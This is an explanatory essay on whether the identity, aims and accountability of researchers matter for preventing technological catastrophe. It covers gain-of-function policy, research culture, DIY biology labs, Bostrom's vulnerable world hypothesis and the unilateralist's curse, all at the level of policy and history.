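# Does It Matter Who Does Science, and Why, for Preventing Technological Catastrophe?

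## What is in dispute

Some scientific research could contribute to a global catastrophe. Physicists gave states nuclear weapons, biologists may become able to engineer pathogens worse than any natural disease, and attempts to cool the climate or build advanced AI could go wrong and harm everyone at once. Scientists, funders and governments have argued since the 1940s about how to reduce that danger. Much of the argument is about whether it matters who does the research, who pays for it, what it is for, and who can stop it.

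In July 2026, for example, the United States Government (2026) cut off federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly, experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous and could do serious damage to society. Officials wrote that such work should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Yet a company that takes no federal money and pays for the same experiment itself does not breach the policy. The government only encourages such a company to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may count against it if it later seeks federal funds.

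A government has decent legal and moral reasons to begin with the research it funds, even though an escaped virus spreads just as fast if a private investor paid for the work. The government can attach conditions to its own grants, but officials acknowledge in a footnote that a ban covering every American laboratory would need a new statute. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the executive order behind the policy, had given them 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding and a legislative proposal for any gaps in their authority. In July 2026, private funding was still a matter for a working group to explore. The moral reason concerns what a state owes the people whose taxes it spends. The health department's announcement, HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research*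 (2026), presents the policy as a way to keep taxpayer-funded research from exposing Americans to biological risks. Neither reason implies that private laboratories are safer, and if nobody inspects them, they may well be less safe.

### Terms

Extreme technological risk is the chance that a technology, or research towards it, causes a global catastrophe or human extinction. There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted to the British Parliament for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, says that key works use the loss of a tenth of the human population or, on lower thresholds, more than 10 million deaths. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's premature extinction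 or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A plague that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe without being an existential one.

Beckstead and Ord also argue for worrying more about technology than about asteroids. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in any given century, their chance of lasting this long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2000, which is under 2%. So the natural risk per century is probably smaller than 1 in 500. Only survivors can make this calculation, which weakens the argument somewhat. No comparable record exists for technology. Nuclear weapons are less than a century old, and President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

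Dual-use research is research meant for good ends whose results could also do serious harm. Beckstead and Ord recount that in 2001, Australian researchers modified mousepox, which does not normally kill mice, and accidentally produced a virus with a 60% fatality rate, even in mice immune to the original. By 2003, another team had made a version that killed all of them, but had also found therapies that protected mice against it. At least in this case, it was hard to get the therapy without the deadlier virus, which is why people who agree about the facts can disagree about whether to allow the work. Gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger properties, raise the same difficulty. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP, the microbiologists' society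 ASM objects that the American restrictions will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

Biosafety means preventing accidental release or infection, while biosecurity means preventing theft or deliberate misuse. A laboratory can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, good ventilation and careful technique don't stop an employee from stealing a sample.

Research governance is everything that steers research, including laws, funding conditions, review bodies, professional norms, training and culture. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that governance is "how technologies are shaped and steered" and that people too often reduce it to how governments regulate them. That narrow definition leaves out, for example, a professor who talks a student out of a reckless experiment, so it rules out the view that culture matters before anyone looks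 at the evidence. But the wide definition covers everything from criminal law to the culture of a single laboratory, which makes "does governance work?" too vague to answer unless it is asked about each instrument separately.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about dangerous research tend to conflate who does it, what it is for, and to whom the researchers answer. These can vary independently. Suppose a virologist working on a vaccine at a public university moves to a small company to continue the project. The researcher and the purpose are the same, but the university's review board no longer has any authority over her. If a defence ministry then hired her to build a weapon, she might well answer to more people and face more inspections than before, but the purpose of her work would be much worse.

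The question of who does science covers people's skill, training and conscience. Sundaram cares about it because people carry out science, so their characters and training affect what comes of it. The question also covers how many people are involved. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge point out that a single nation, or even a wealthy individual, could in principle decide to start geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate or other large-scale features. The average climate scientist's character would then matter less than the character of whoever went ahead.

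Ends are what the work is for, such as a cure, a profit, a weapon or plain curiosity. Answerability is about who can demand an explanation and who can order a halt. Funding involves both, which is part of why disputes over it get so confused. A funder chooses the purpose when it chooses the project, and it can also require inspections as a condition of the grant. Someone who defends an experiment by saying that the scientists only want to prevent the next pandemic is describing its ends, not whether anyone could stop them if they were wrong.

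### Four routes from research to catastrophe

How much each question matters depends on how the harm comes about.

One route is accident, as when a worker catches what she is studying or a filter fails. Purpose matters here mostly because it determines whether the experiment takes place at all. Once the work is under way, a pathogen that leaks from a vaccine project is as contagious as one that leaks from a weapons project. The risk then depends on how competent the people are and whether they answer to somebody who can inspect the laboratory and close it. Accidents can also happen outside the laboratory, when a technology is in use. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh described nuclear near misses in which someone loaded the wrong training tape into a computer, or operators mistook flocks of geese for incoming missiles. In their geoengineering case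 study, he and Price raise the possibility that a country might spray cooling particles into the upper atmosphere, stop suddenly, and set off catastrophic warming.

Misuse is different because someone intends the harm. If that person is an insider, prevention depends almost entirely on who does the research, and the remedies are vetting and observant colleagues. If an outsider steals the pathogen, the researchers' good character offers little protection, and it matters more whether anyone requires them to secure their samples. Beckstead and Ord think the problem will grow because engineering a virus takes modest knowledge and equipment compared with building a nuclear weapon. They consider it possible that within a few decades a single undetected terrorist group could develop and release an engineered pathogen.

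When research is intended to produce a weapon, its purpose matters most. The staff may be careful and loyal, and may report every week to a government that wants the weapon. This accountability makes an accident less likely, but it also makes the weapon more likely to be built. Any check must come from scientists who refuse to take part or from a body outside that government, such as an international inspectorate.

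The remaining route is the publication of dangerous knowledge. A paper written to help vaccine designers can be read just as easily by someone who intends harm, so the author's purpose stops mattering once the paper is published. Mistakes are also hardest to reverse on this route, because a laboratory can destroy a virus but nobody can recall a method that thousands of people have read. Before publication, much depends on the author's judgement and on whether an editor, funder or review board can ask her to leave something out. The US government only suggests that journals "consider" stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous experiments.

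### The Collingridge dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge argued that people usually do not know in advance which research is dangerous, and that by the time they find out, it is hard to act. A technology is easiest to control early, when its effects are least known. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes his reasoning, which he based partly on the history of the car. When there were few cars, hardly anyone could have said what their exhaust would do to a city, so there was little basis for regulating it. Once millions of dirty cars were on the road, the harm was plain, but manufacturers and drivers had strong reasons to resist regulation.

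Taken strictly, Collingridge's dilemma would mean that society can never control a new technology. The law review article rejects that reading as contrary to experience. Cars did get cleaner, commercial flying became extremely safe, and civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the strongest example of his dilemma, has done far less harm than people in the 1970s expected. But according to the article, rules that arrive late can catch up only if nature can withstand the harm in the meantime without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. That condition may fail for extreme technological risks, and society may not get the chance to learn from limited harm that it had with polluting cars.

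The same article is more hopeful about acting at the research stage. It lists the risks imposed by scientific research itself, as opposed to the technology that people deploy later, among those that societies have managed relatively well. Research is also the early phase in Collingridge's sequence, before an industry has grown up around the result. But in this phase the people who know most about the danger are usually the researchers, who want to do the experiment. The article cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and other natural resources, which found steady political pressure to read uncertain evidence optimistically so that exploitation can continue. If something similar happens in laboratories, it matters a good deal who interprets the uncertainty.

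### Origins of the debate

Scientists started this argument after the Manhattan Project, when physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb, including Leo Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer, warned publicly about it. The Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, dates from those years. The philosopher Bertrand Russell saw early on that the problem went beyond the bomb, and wrote to Albert Einstein that the dangers of bacteriological warfare "may before long become just as great". He proposed a single world government with a monopoly on military force.

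The manifesto that Russell and Einstein issued in 1955 led to the Pugwash conferences, meetings on the dangers of nuclear and other weapons. National groups came to host them, each with its own methods and way of raising money. Sundaram points out that men who believed in strong control from above left behind a decentralised network of people talking to one another. Both parts of the later dispute, over binding authority and over scientists' own sense of responsibility, were already present.

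The subject took its present academic form at Cambridge. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn proposed a centre, which became CSER, to study what the university called "extinction-level" risks from technology. Its flagship programme, Managing Extreme Technological Risk, began in October 2015 under Price with a three-year grant of $2,744,668. The funder's page for the grant, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, states the fear that new technologies might put catastrophic power in "dangerously few human hands", or, with AI, take it out of human hands altogether. According to CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*, the programme's hypothesis was that researchers from many disciplines would find new approaches to these dangers by studying them together in one centre with close links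 to technologists and policy-makers.

A book from the programme, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, edited by Catherine Rhodes, followed in 2024. Several of its chapters are more about the habits of ordinary science than about particular weapons or germs. *Extreme Risk and the Culture of Science* (Sundaram and Currie, 2024) discusses two challenges that arise where extreme risk and scientific culture meet. Price's chapter, *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, concerns the scientist who suspects a new kind of catastrophe. Data on such a risk will be scarce, so she has to speculate, and colleagues may dismiss her as a doomsayer with odd opinions. If she is right, ignoring her would do enormous harm.

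Four views have come out of this history. Sundaram and others who stress research culture hold that scientists' training, incentives and sense of responsibility strongly affect how dangerous technologies develop, and that people who think only of regulation neglect most of the available ways to steer that development. Advocates of outside control want binding rules, set and enforced by a body independent of both researchers and funders. They reply that good habits cannot be enough when one reckless laboratory could cause the catastrophe. Others focus first on funding, and argue that whoever decides what to fund, and for what purpose, has largely settled which dangers will exist before any reviewer sees a proposal. Sceptics doubt that research governance achieves much, because forbidden work can move elsewhere, and they add that it can do harm by delaying vaccines and treatments needed in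 an outbreak.

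## The view that researchers and their culture shape the danger

Scientists make many of the decisions that affect safety before any regulator hears of them. They pick the question, the organism and the method, and they decide whether to mention a worry to a colleague. On this view, those decisions depend heavily on research culture, meaning the habits, incentives and shared expectations that shape researchers' choices. Sundaram and Currie wrote their 2024 chapter on the subject together but approach it differently in their separate work. Sundaram, who works on biological risk at CSER, asks how to steer research, while Adrian Currie, a philosopher, asks what kinds of research the scientific profession rewards.

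### The argument

Sundaram claims that scientists' characters and training affect the consequences of their work. Suppose two virologists have the same equipment and follow the same rules. One habitually asks whether she could answer her research question just as well with a harmless relative of the virus, because her old supervisor always asked that. The other has never heard anyone ask it, and so runs a larger risk.

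Incentives matter as well as habits. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie describes how seeking credit from their peers narrows what scientists try. Those same peers sit on grant panels, where they prefer proposals with clear goals and likely results. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea also risks the careers of everyone she employs. Jobs are scarce, too. Currie cites a 2017 editorial in *Nature* according to which only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post. In these conditions, most people stay close to what has already worked, which Currie calls a "cold" search, as opposed to a "hot" one that jumps to distant possibilities.

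The same pressures discourage warnings. A scientist who says that her own field could cause a catastrophe takes a risk. Currie notes that once a technology gets "a whiff of the illegitimate", it can quickly lose new researchers and funding. Her colleagues therefore have some reason to want her to keep quiet. If she does, a review board may never consider the danger.

More adventurous science would not necessarily be safer. Scientists who explore distant possibilities might produce something terrible that their cautious colleagues would never have tried. Currie mainly worries that the profession is badly set up to *study* existential risks, which are unprecedented and cut across disciplines, and he calls his own list of causes speculative. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, also discuss how incentives affect the choice between safe and risky projects,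 but by risk they mean the chance that a project fails. A project that is very safe for a scientist's career can still endanger other people, for example if it adds another dangerous virus to a well-funded series. So this work makes it plausible that incentives affect what scientists try and say, but not that any particular change to those incentives would reduce the danger.

Formal rules have limits, on this view, because lawmakers tend to act late, for the reasons Collingridge gave. Sundaram adds that they may not understand the science well enough to act effectively. She distinguishes the scientist, who understands the experiment and so is "an authority" on it, from the official, who has power over it and so is "in authority." Officials also see research only at a few points, such as a grant application or an inspection, while the people in the laboratory make choices that affect safety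 every day.

Sundaram concludes that the usual debate offers a false choice between two approaches. In the first, governments decide in advance which research is safe and direct scientists towards it. In the second, scientists do as they please and a market, perhaps for insurance, drives out the riskiest work. She rejects the second for extreme risks because no insurer could pay out after human extinction. She objects that the first treats governance as gatekeeping, which can stop a project but can't make a scientist think of a safer one. Teachers, supervisors and colleagues sometimes can, so her definition of governance includes them.

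In her own survey of the disciplines, she finds that pathogen researchers engage little with wider ethical or social questions beyond what biosafety law demands. Concerns about safety and security have usually come from outsiders, such as epidemiologists and biosecurity specialists. This is awkward for the view, because there is not yet much of a culture to rely on in a field where a mistake could be among the worst. One could also take it as a reason to work on that field's culture.

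### Ways to change a culture

Teaching is an obvious place to start changing research culture, because new scientists arrive every year. Sundaram thinks many researchers understand risk only as danger to themselves and their labmates, and may never have heard of existential risk. She suggests compulsory modules tailored to each discipline. Engineers already take ethics courses, and synthetic biologists and computer scientists are beginning to. Some students might go on to study extreme risks full time, and the rest would at least find it normal to talk about them.

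A course won't help much if the student then joins a laboratory whose head doesn't care. In the natural sciences, the senior researcher sets the direction and controls the money, materials and equipment, so a doctoral student who objects to an experiment may be opposing the person her career depends on. Sundaram wants students to learn how to handle ethical grey areas without damaging their prospects. She also wants universities to treat responsibility as a core part of scientific education, so that a student can get support even if her supervisor is unwilling. The university's support seems much more important, since advice on tact doesn't change who controls the laboratory. But universities also want the grants that senior researchers bring in, and it is unclear how often they would side with the student.

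Professional bodies can reach established scientists, who finished their courses long ago. Many have codes of ethics, but Sundaram finds that these mostly cover conduct within the discipline, such as plagiarism, discrimination and the consent of research subjects. She would add a responsibility to the world at large and have the bodies disclose any money they take from arms and fossil fuel companies. She also wants them to connect working scientists with arms control. Officials of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, for instance, could ask institutions to nominate a varied group of scientists for the yearly meeting of experts. She says the same people tend to attend every year, typically those whose research is already notorious for its risks.

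Oaths and collective statements are meant to solve a different problem, scientists' reluctance to speak first. Sundaram believes that many established scientists worry about existential risk in private. If a hundred of them sign something together, no one has to be the lone doomsayer, and their students learn that it is acceptable to voice such worries. Doctors have long had the Hippocratic Oath. More recently, the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility has asked scientists and engineers to sign a Science Oath for the Climate, promising to take professional and personal action and to speak out publicly. AI researchers have used open letters and conferences, including one deliberately modelled on Asilomar, the 1975 meeting at which biologists agreed limits on early genetic engineering. Sundaram offers no evidence that signing changes people's behaviour, and the people most willing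 to sign are presumably the most likely to act responsibly or speak out anyway.

In 2020 NeurIPS, a major AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the ethical aspects and future societal consequences of their work. Anyone who wants to publish there has to think about these questions at least once. But authors write their statements after they have done the research, when they have a strong incentive to conclude that it was harmless.

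Sundaram also wants scientists to work with policymakers at every stage, and to explain extreme risks to the public, who can pressure governments through their votes. Here scientific culture supports outside rules instead of replacing them. Scientists who advise on rules for their own field have a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to follow her suggestion to draw advisers from many fields.

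### Community biology laboratories

If a good culture can keep research safe, community laboratories are a natural place to look for it, because no university or company supervises the work. Their members belong to a movement called DIY biology and work in shared spaces and sometimes at home. The movement is fairly small. The book chapter *Biohacking* reports that the website DIYbio.org listed 109 groups worldwide in September 2020, and that roughly half had their own laboratory. Critics fear that a lone amateur could engineer a pathogen, by accident or on purpose, with nobody watching.

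Brookings' *Do it yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* states the common fear that most DIY biologists have little or no formal training. But *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) cites a 2021 survey of the community in which 92% of respondents had at least some college education and 76% held or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences. The two sources may be describing different people. Brookings' count of nearly 30,000 Americans includes "enthusiasts" and "followers", many of whom may never have run an experiment, while people who answer a community survey are more likely to be active.

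*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) observes that the members who do sophisticated experiments tend to be trained biologists, while amateurs struggle with even simple ones. This makes amateurs less worrying, but it also means that the people most able to do harm tend to have training.

Sundaram describes how the laboratories supervise their members. Many interview and screen applicants. Some require people to work in pairs or groups, so that somebody else sees each experiment and can ask about it. Members can easily reach whoever is responsible for safety, and because they help run the laboratory, they know that one person's accident could ruin its reputation. At BioCurious, a community laboratory in Silicon Valley, even a professional biologist must take a safety orientation before working in the wet lab. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* adds that a BioCurious committee reviews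 any request to use an organism not on an approved list, and can change or reject the experiment.

The movement also has written standards. According to *About DIYbio.org*, American groups and delegates from five European countries drafted its first codes of ethics at congresses in London and San Francisco in 2011. Sundaram found that many laboratories require members to accept the code. This gives it more force than an oath, because a laboratory can turn away anyone who refuses. In 2020 several laboratory leaders worked with policy and safety experts, including the president of the American Biological Safety Association, to publish the *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*. It covers biological, chemical and equipment safety, and problems that universities seldom face, such as how to interview prospective members or what to consider when children take part at a festival.

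Sundaram concludes from interviews with people in the movement that founders often deliberately design these spaces to "promote a culture of trust, accountability and responsibility". Interviews are decent evidence for that because they can show which rules exist and why people adopted them, and they make it hard to keep describing the organised laboratories as a wild west. But they don't tell us how often accidents happen, or whether screening has ever kept out somebody dangerous. Sundaram also acknowledges that the people interviewed have a large incentive to be *seen* to behave responsibly.

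Interviews may also miss the people who matter most, those who work with no partner to ask questions and no committee to say no. Sundaram accepts that some DIY biologists work entirely alone. Eireiner interviewed 23 people in Britain, Germany and Canada, whom she found largely through events, community laboratories and referrals, and she warns that her sample may under-represent those who work independently or at home. Accounts differ on how many such people exist. Brett Edwards, a researcher at the University of Bath, told the Wellcome Collection that "No one's in the garage. They're just sat in the lab after five." Yet Eireiner's Canadian interviewees talked openly about their home laboratories, and one had a fully functional laboratory in a garage by 2010. Some of her interviewees in Britain and Germany avoided the subject.

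Culture is also difficult to separate from law here, because national biosafety rules apply to all of these laboratories. The Wilson Center notes that European laboratories need a licence for genetic modification, and that the FBI has invited leaders of the movement to conferences on preventing bioterrorism. Canada's public health agency hosted two national DIY biology summits. CSER's *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021), a summary of Sundaram's research, asks whether unregulated work must be unsafe, and whether oversight necessarily makes practice safer. Answering these questions would require accident records, not just interviews, from similar laboratories with and without oversight.

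*Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (2023) reviews several calls for stricter control and concludes that the present framework, which relies mainly on self-regulation, appears adequate for now. This is partly because government agencies seem to regulate the products effectively once they reach the market. That reasoning applies to a home-made gene therapy offered for sale, but much less to an escaped pathogen, which does its damage without being sold.

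### Responsible research and innovation

Research funders have their own version of the idea, called responsible research and innovation. Stilgoe and Guston, in *Responsible research and innovation*, trace part of it to Guston's 2002 proposal for university centres to counterbalance growing commercial norms. The European Commission later made the approach a theme throughout Horizon 2020, its research funding programme, partly because policymakers wanted to hear objections to new technologies earlier. Europeans had rejected genetically modified crops, and a Dutch plan to install smart energy meters had failed after officials recognised the privacy concerns too late.

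Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, adopted a framework called AREA, for anticipation, reflection, engagement and action. Researchers are supposed to consider what their work might lead to, question their own aims and assumptions, talk to people outside the project, and change course if necessary. For example, a team that wants to alter a virus to study how it spreads would ask at the planning stage who else could use the results, and whether a less dangerous study would do. The researchers take responsibility for looking ahead, whereas lawyers usually ask who was responsible after something has gone wrong.

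Unlike a worried colleague, a funder can make this exercise a condition of the money. But applicants may do no more than write a good paragraph. Stilgoe and Guston say that earlier efforts of this kind often relied on volunteers from a narrow group, such as academic scientists and engineers. The aims are also much broader than preventing catastrophe. René von Schomberg's definition, which Stilgoe and Guston quote, concerns the ethical acceptability, sustainability and social desirability of innovation and its "marketable products". The public might find a new vaccine highly desirable even if the experiments behind it were extremely dangerous.

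Stilgoe and Guston are also less comfortable than Sundaram with self-governance, meaning rules and restraints that researchers set and enforce among themselves. They call the idea "irreparably problematic". Scientists disagree about what is acceptable, and more science will not always settle their disagreements, so they need something like politics to reach a decision. If that is right, improving scientists' culture can't give them the right to decide for everyone else what is acceptable, though it can make them take the question more seriously.

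### People who reject the culture

The main objection is that culture can't stop someone who rejects it. Almost every measure described so far depends on people caring what their colleagues think. A terrorist doesn't care, and neither does a scientist who is convinced that his colleagues are timid and that his experiment will save millions of lives. One such person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Envisioning grassroots science* points out that DIY biology builds its identity on non-conformity, so the movement may well attract some of the people least inclined to follow a code of conduct.

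Even scientists who care about the culture may shape it to suit themselves. The biologist Carl Bergstrom says in FQxI's *Risky Business* that if scientists govern themselves, "they won't choose the reward scheme that makes science most efficient". He is talking about efficiency rather than danger, but if scientists can't be trusted to choose the most efficient rewards, they probably can't be relied on to choose the safest ones either.

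Sundaram replies that she never proposed to rely on culture alone. Science is too varied, and scientists' incentives conflict too much, for any single approach to work, so she wants an "almost federated system" in which laws, professional rules and informal norms operate together. She draws on Silja Voeneky, who writes about international law and global risks and describes a similar mixture of treaties, national law and private standards. The layers can make up for one another's weaknesses. An inspector may learn of a secret experiment only because a technician felt a duty to report it, and the report is of little use unless a statute gives the inspector the power to close the laboratory. Voeneky argues that a moratorium, or agreed pause, can be more effective than a treaty if the scientists concerned support it and journals refuse to publish work that violates it.

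This is a good answer for anyone who works among colleagues or hopes to publish. It is weaker for a loner, who has no technician, and for a terrorist, who doesn't care about journals. It is weaker still when a government wants the dangerous research, because that government may control the law, the laboratory and the scientists' careers. Sundaram asks what place her kind of governance has under a regime that demands a particular technology, but leaves the question open.

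Her reply also fits poorly with the end of her chapter, where she writes that the best hope is "more education and more thoughtful engagement". If the layers depend on one another, education is the best hope only where it is the missing layer. That may be true of pathogen research at universities, where she found little ethical discussion. For a skilled person working alone in a garage, controlling what he can buy would probably help more. Arthur Caplan and colleagues have proposed a control of this kind. Companies that sell genetic sequences would have to register with an international clearinghouse, monitor their orders, and check that anyone buying material open to misuse has suitable credentials, training and containment facilities.

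## The view that only binding outside control is enough

Advocates of outside control start their argument with those whom a good research culture can't influence, such as a loner or a government that wants a weapon. They disagree about how powerful an outside body would have to be to stop such people or governments, and their proposals range from compulsory insurance to a world government.

### Russell's world government

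Bertrand Russell's *The Impact of Science on Society* includes a lecture, first given at the Royal Society of Medicine in London in November 1949, on whether a society built on science could last. Russell argued that humanity's ability to achieve its aims was growing faster than its ability to choose them sensibly. He said humanity had survived so far through ignorance and incompetence, so more knowledge without more wisdom would make matters worse.

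Russell based his case for world government on war and population, and hardly mentioned the control of research. He argued that machinery, fertilisers and better transport let the population grow until food runs short. Independent nations then see military power as the only way to avoid starving, and they fight with weapons that science keeps improving. He saw two ways for this to end. Either one power or group of powers would win and set up a single government with a monopoly of armed force, or civilisation would decline until nobody could wage a scientific war, by which time science would be extinct.

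Five years later, in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Russell (1954) still put a single world government first among the conditions for a stable scientific society. The others, in Sundaram's summary, were enough economic equality to remove envy, a low birth rate everywhere, and scope for individual initiative. She notes that he thought these depended partly on the first.

Part of this now looks wrong, since birth rates have fallen across most of the world without a world government. Russell's point about rival states holds up better, because a national regulator can do little when its own government wants a weapon. But the argument has little bearing on accidents, since a world government that commanded every army could still run a laboratory with a faulty filter.

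### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that also covers inventions individuals could use. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black one so far by luck.

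To show what a technology that destroys civilization by default might look like, Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs material that is very hard to produce, which helps explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs had been easy to make, a government could have banned physics, but the secret would have leaked, or scientists abroad would have rediscovered it. Sooner or later a few people would have started destroying cities.

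Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. This threshold is lower than the one for an existential catastrophe.

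The semi-anarchic default condition is the world as it is now, and he defines it by three features. States can't watch people closely enough to stop almost every attempt by an individual or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they number more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

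Bostrom considers four remedies. The first is to restrict technology. He thinks that stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours holding back especially dangerous work. The second is to change people's motives, and his argument here counts against relying on research culture. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. If a single attacker is enough, reducing the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 achieves almost nothing. Halving helps only if the number needed falls between those two figures, and he thinks it could just as easily be one, a hundred, or many thousands. He makes an exception for the first few years of a technology, when perhaps only the staff of certain laboratories can use it and screening them could gain time.

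The remaining remedies are extremely effective policing and effective global governance. For policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers step in if somebody seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. Global governance would also be necessary, because some states would refuse to police their citizens this closely, and a pathogen that could kill billions could come from a single lax country. States may also want to use destructive technology themselves.

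Bostrom doesn't recommend building any of this. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that it gives one reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, a reason people would have to weigh against serious objections that he mostly leaves aside.

Even a world authority would fail in one of his own cases, where everyone wrongly believes that a technology is safe. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear test would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had misjudged how part of the fuel would behave. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists had also calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they got that right. If they had made a similar mistake, an international regulator working from the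 same calculation would presumably have approved the test, so regulators need to be competent as well as powerful.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also do something disastrous when all its members mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides whether the action is taken, and the most optimistic of many estimates is likely to be too optimistic.

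The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that an experiment would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* laboratories has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to do it. One laboratory holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If the laboratories decide independently, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

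If *p* is 5%, a single laboratory goes ahead 5% of the time. With ten equally careful laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Suppose mandatory independent review then stops four in five of the mistaken experiments. This reduces *p* to 1%, and the chance for ten laboratories to about 10%. If the field grows to fifty laboratories with the same quality of review, the chance rises to about 40% again.

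These figures assume that every laboratory can do the experiment, that all are equally likely to misjudge it, and that one laboratory's mistake is enough to cause the harm. They also assume that the mistakes are independent, which is doubtful because scientists in a field read the same papers and often trained in the same places. If all ten laboratories always made the same mistake together, the chance would stay at 5%. The real chance is probably between 5% and the figure for independent mistakes.

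The probability of a mistake also depends on how bad the idea is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent estimates a project's value with some random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, about 16% of agents wrongly think the project worthwhile, and with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Far fewer agents would misjudge a plainly terrible idea. So the unilateralist's curse matters most for experiments whose dangers are real but hard to judge, as in much dual-use research.

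Giving everybody a veto creates the opposite problem. If ten committees must all approve a good project, and each wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, then by the same arithmetic it has about a 40% chance of being blocked. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution that the other four consider good for the world. In research, the blocked project might be a vaccine. Adding enough reviewers could therefore stop nearly all dangerous experiments, but also a great many useful ones.

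A majority vote does better on both counts. With ten laboratories and *p* at 5%, the chance that six or more are wrong is about three in a million, though shared mistakes would make it much higher. Bostrom and colleagues suggest voting and deferring to existing laws and customs, among other rules, under what they call the principle of conformity. Under this principle, someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse.

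Scientists could adopt this principle without any regulator, so the curse is an argument for deciding together. It supports outside control only if some people won't accept the group's decision. That seems likely enough, since the person most convinced that an experiment will save lives also has the most reason to ignore the vote.

Bostrom and colleagues take seriously the objection that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also suspect that scholars in past ages deferred too much to authority, which offset the unilateralist's curse, whereas modern science rewards originality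 and being first. It's hard to know whether unilateral action has done more good than harm overall, but the benefits of past mavericks are a poor guide to experiments where one failure could kill millions.

### Making researchers pay for the risk

The curse comes from honest mistakes, but incentives also encourage risky research. If a risky experiment succeeds, the scientist gets a publication and her university gets prestige, but if it causes a pandemic, nearly all the victims will be people who had no say in it. Economists call such a loss an external cost, and expect people to take too much risk when others bear the consequences. Beckstead and Ord call reducing existential risk "a global public good", meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others.

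Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, describe a smaller case. In 2007, poorly maintained drainage at Pirbright in England caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Prosecutors couldn't seek damages because they couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent. The government paid for the compulsory slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food.

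Their remedy is to estimate a project's expected harm to the public and include it in the price of the grant. Scientists would still choose which projects to fund, but they would see the full cost. This avoids having to quantify the benefits, which is extremely difficult. When the US government commissioned Gryphon Scientific to study gain-of-function research, the firm quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

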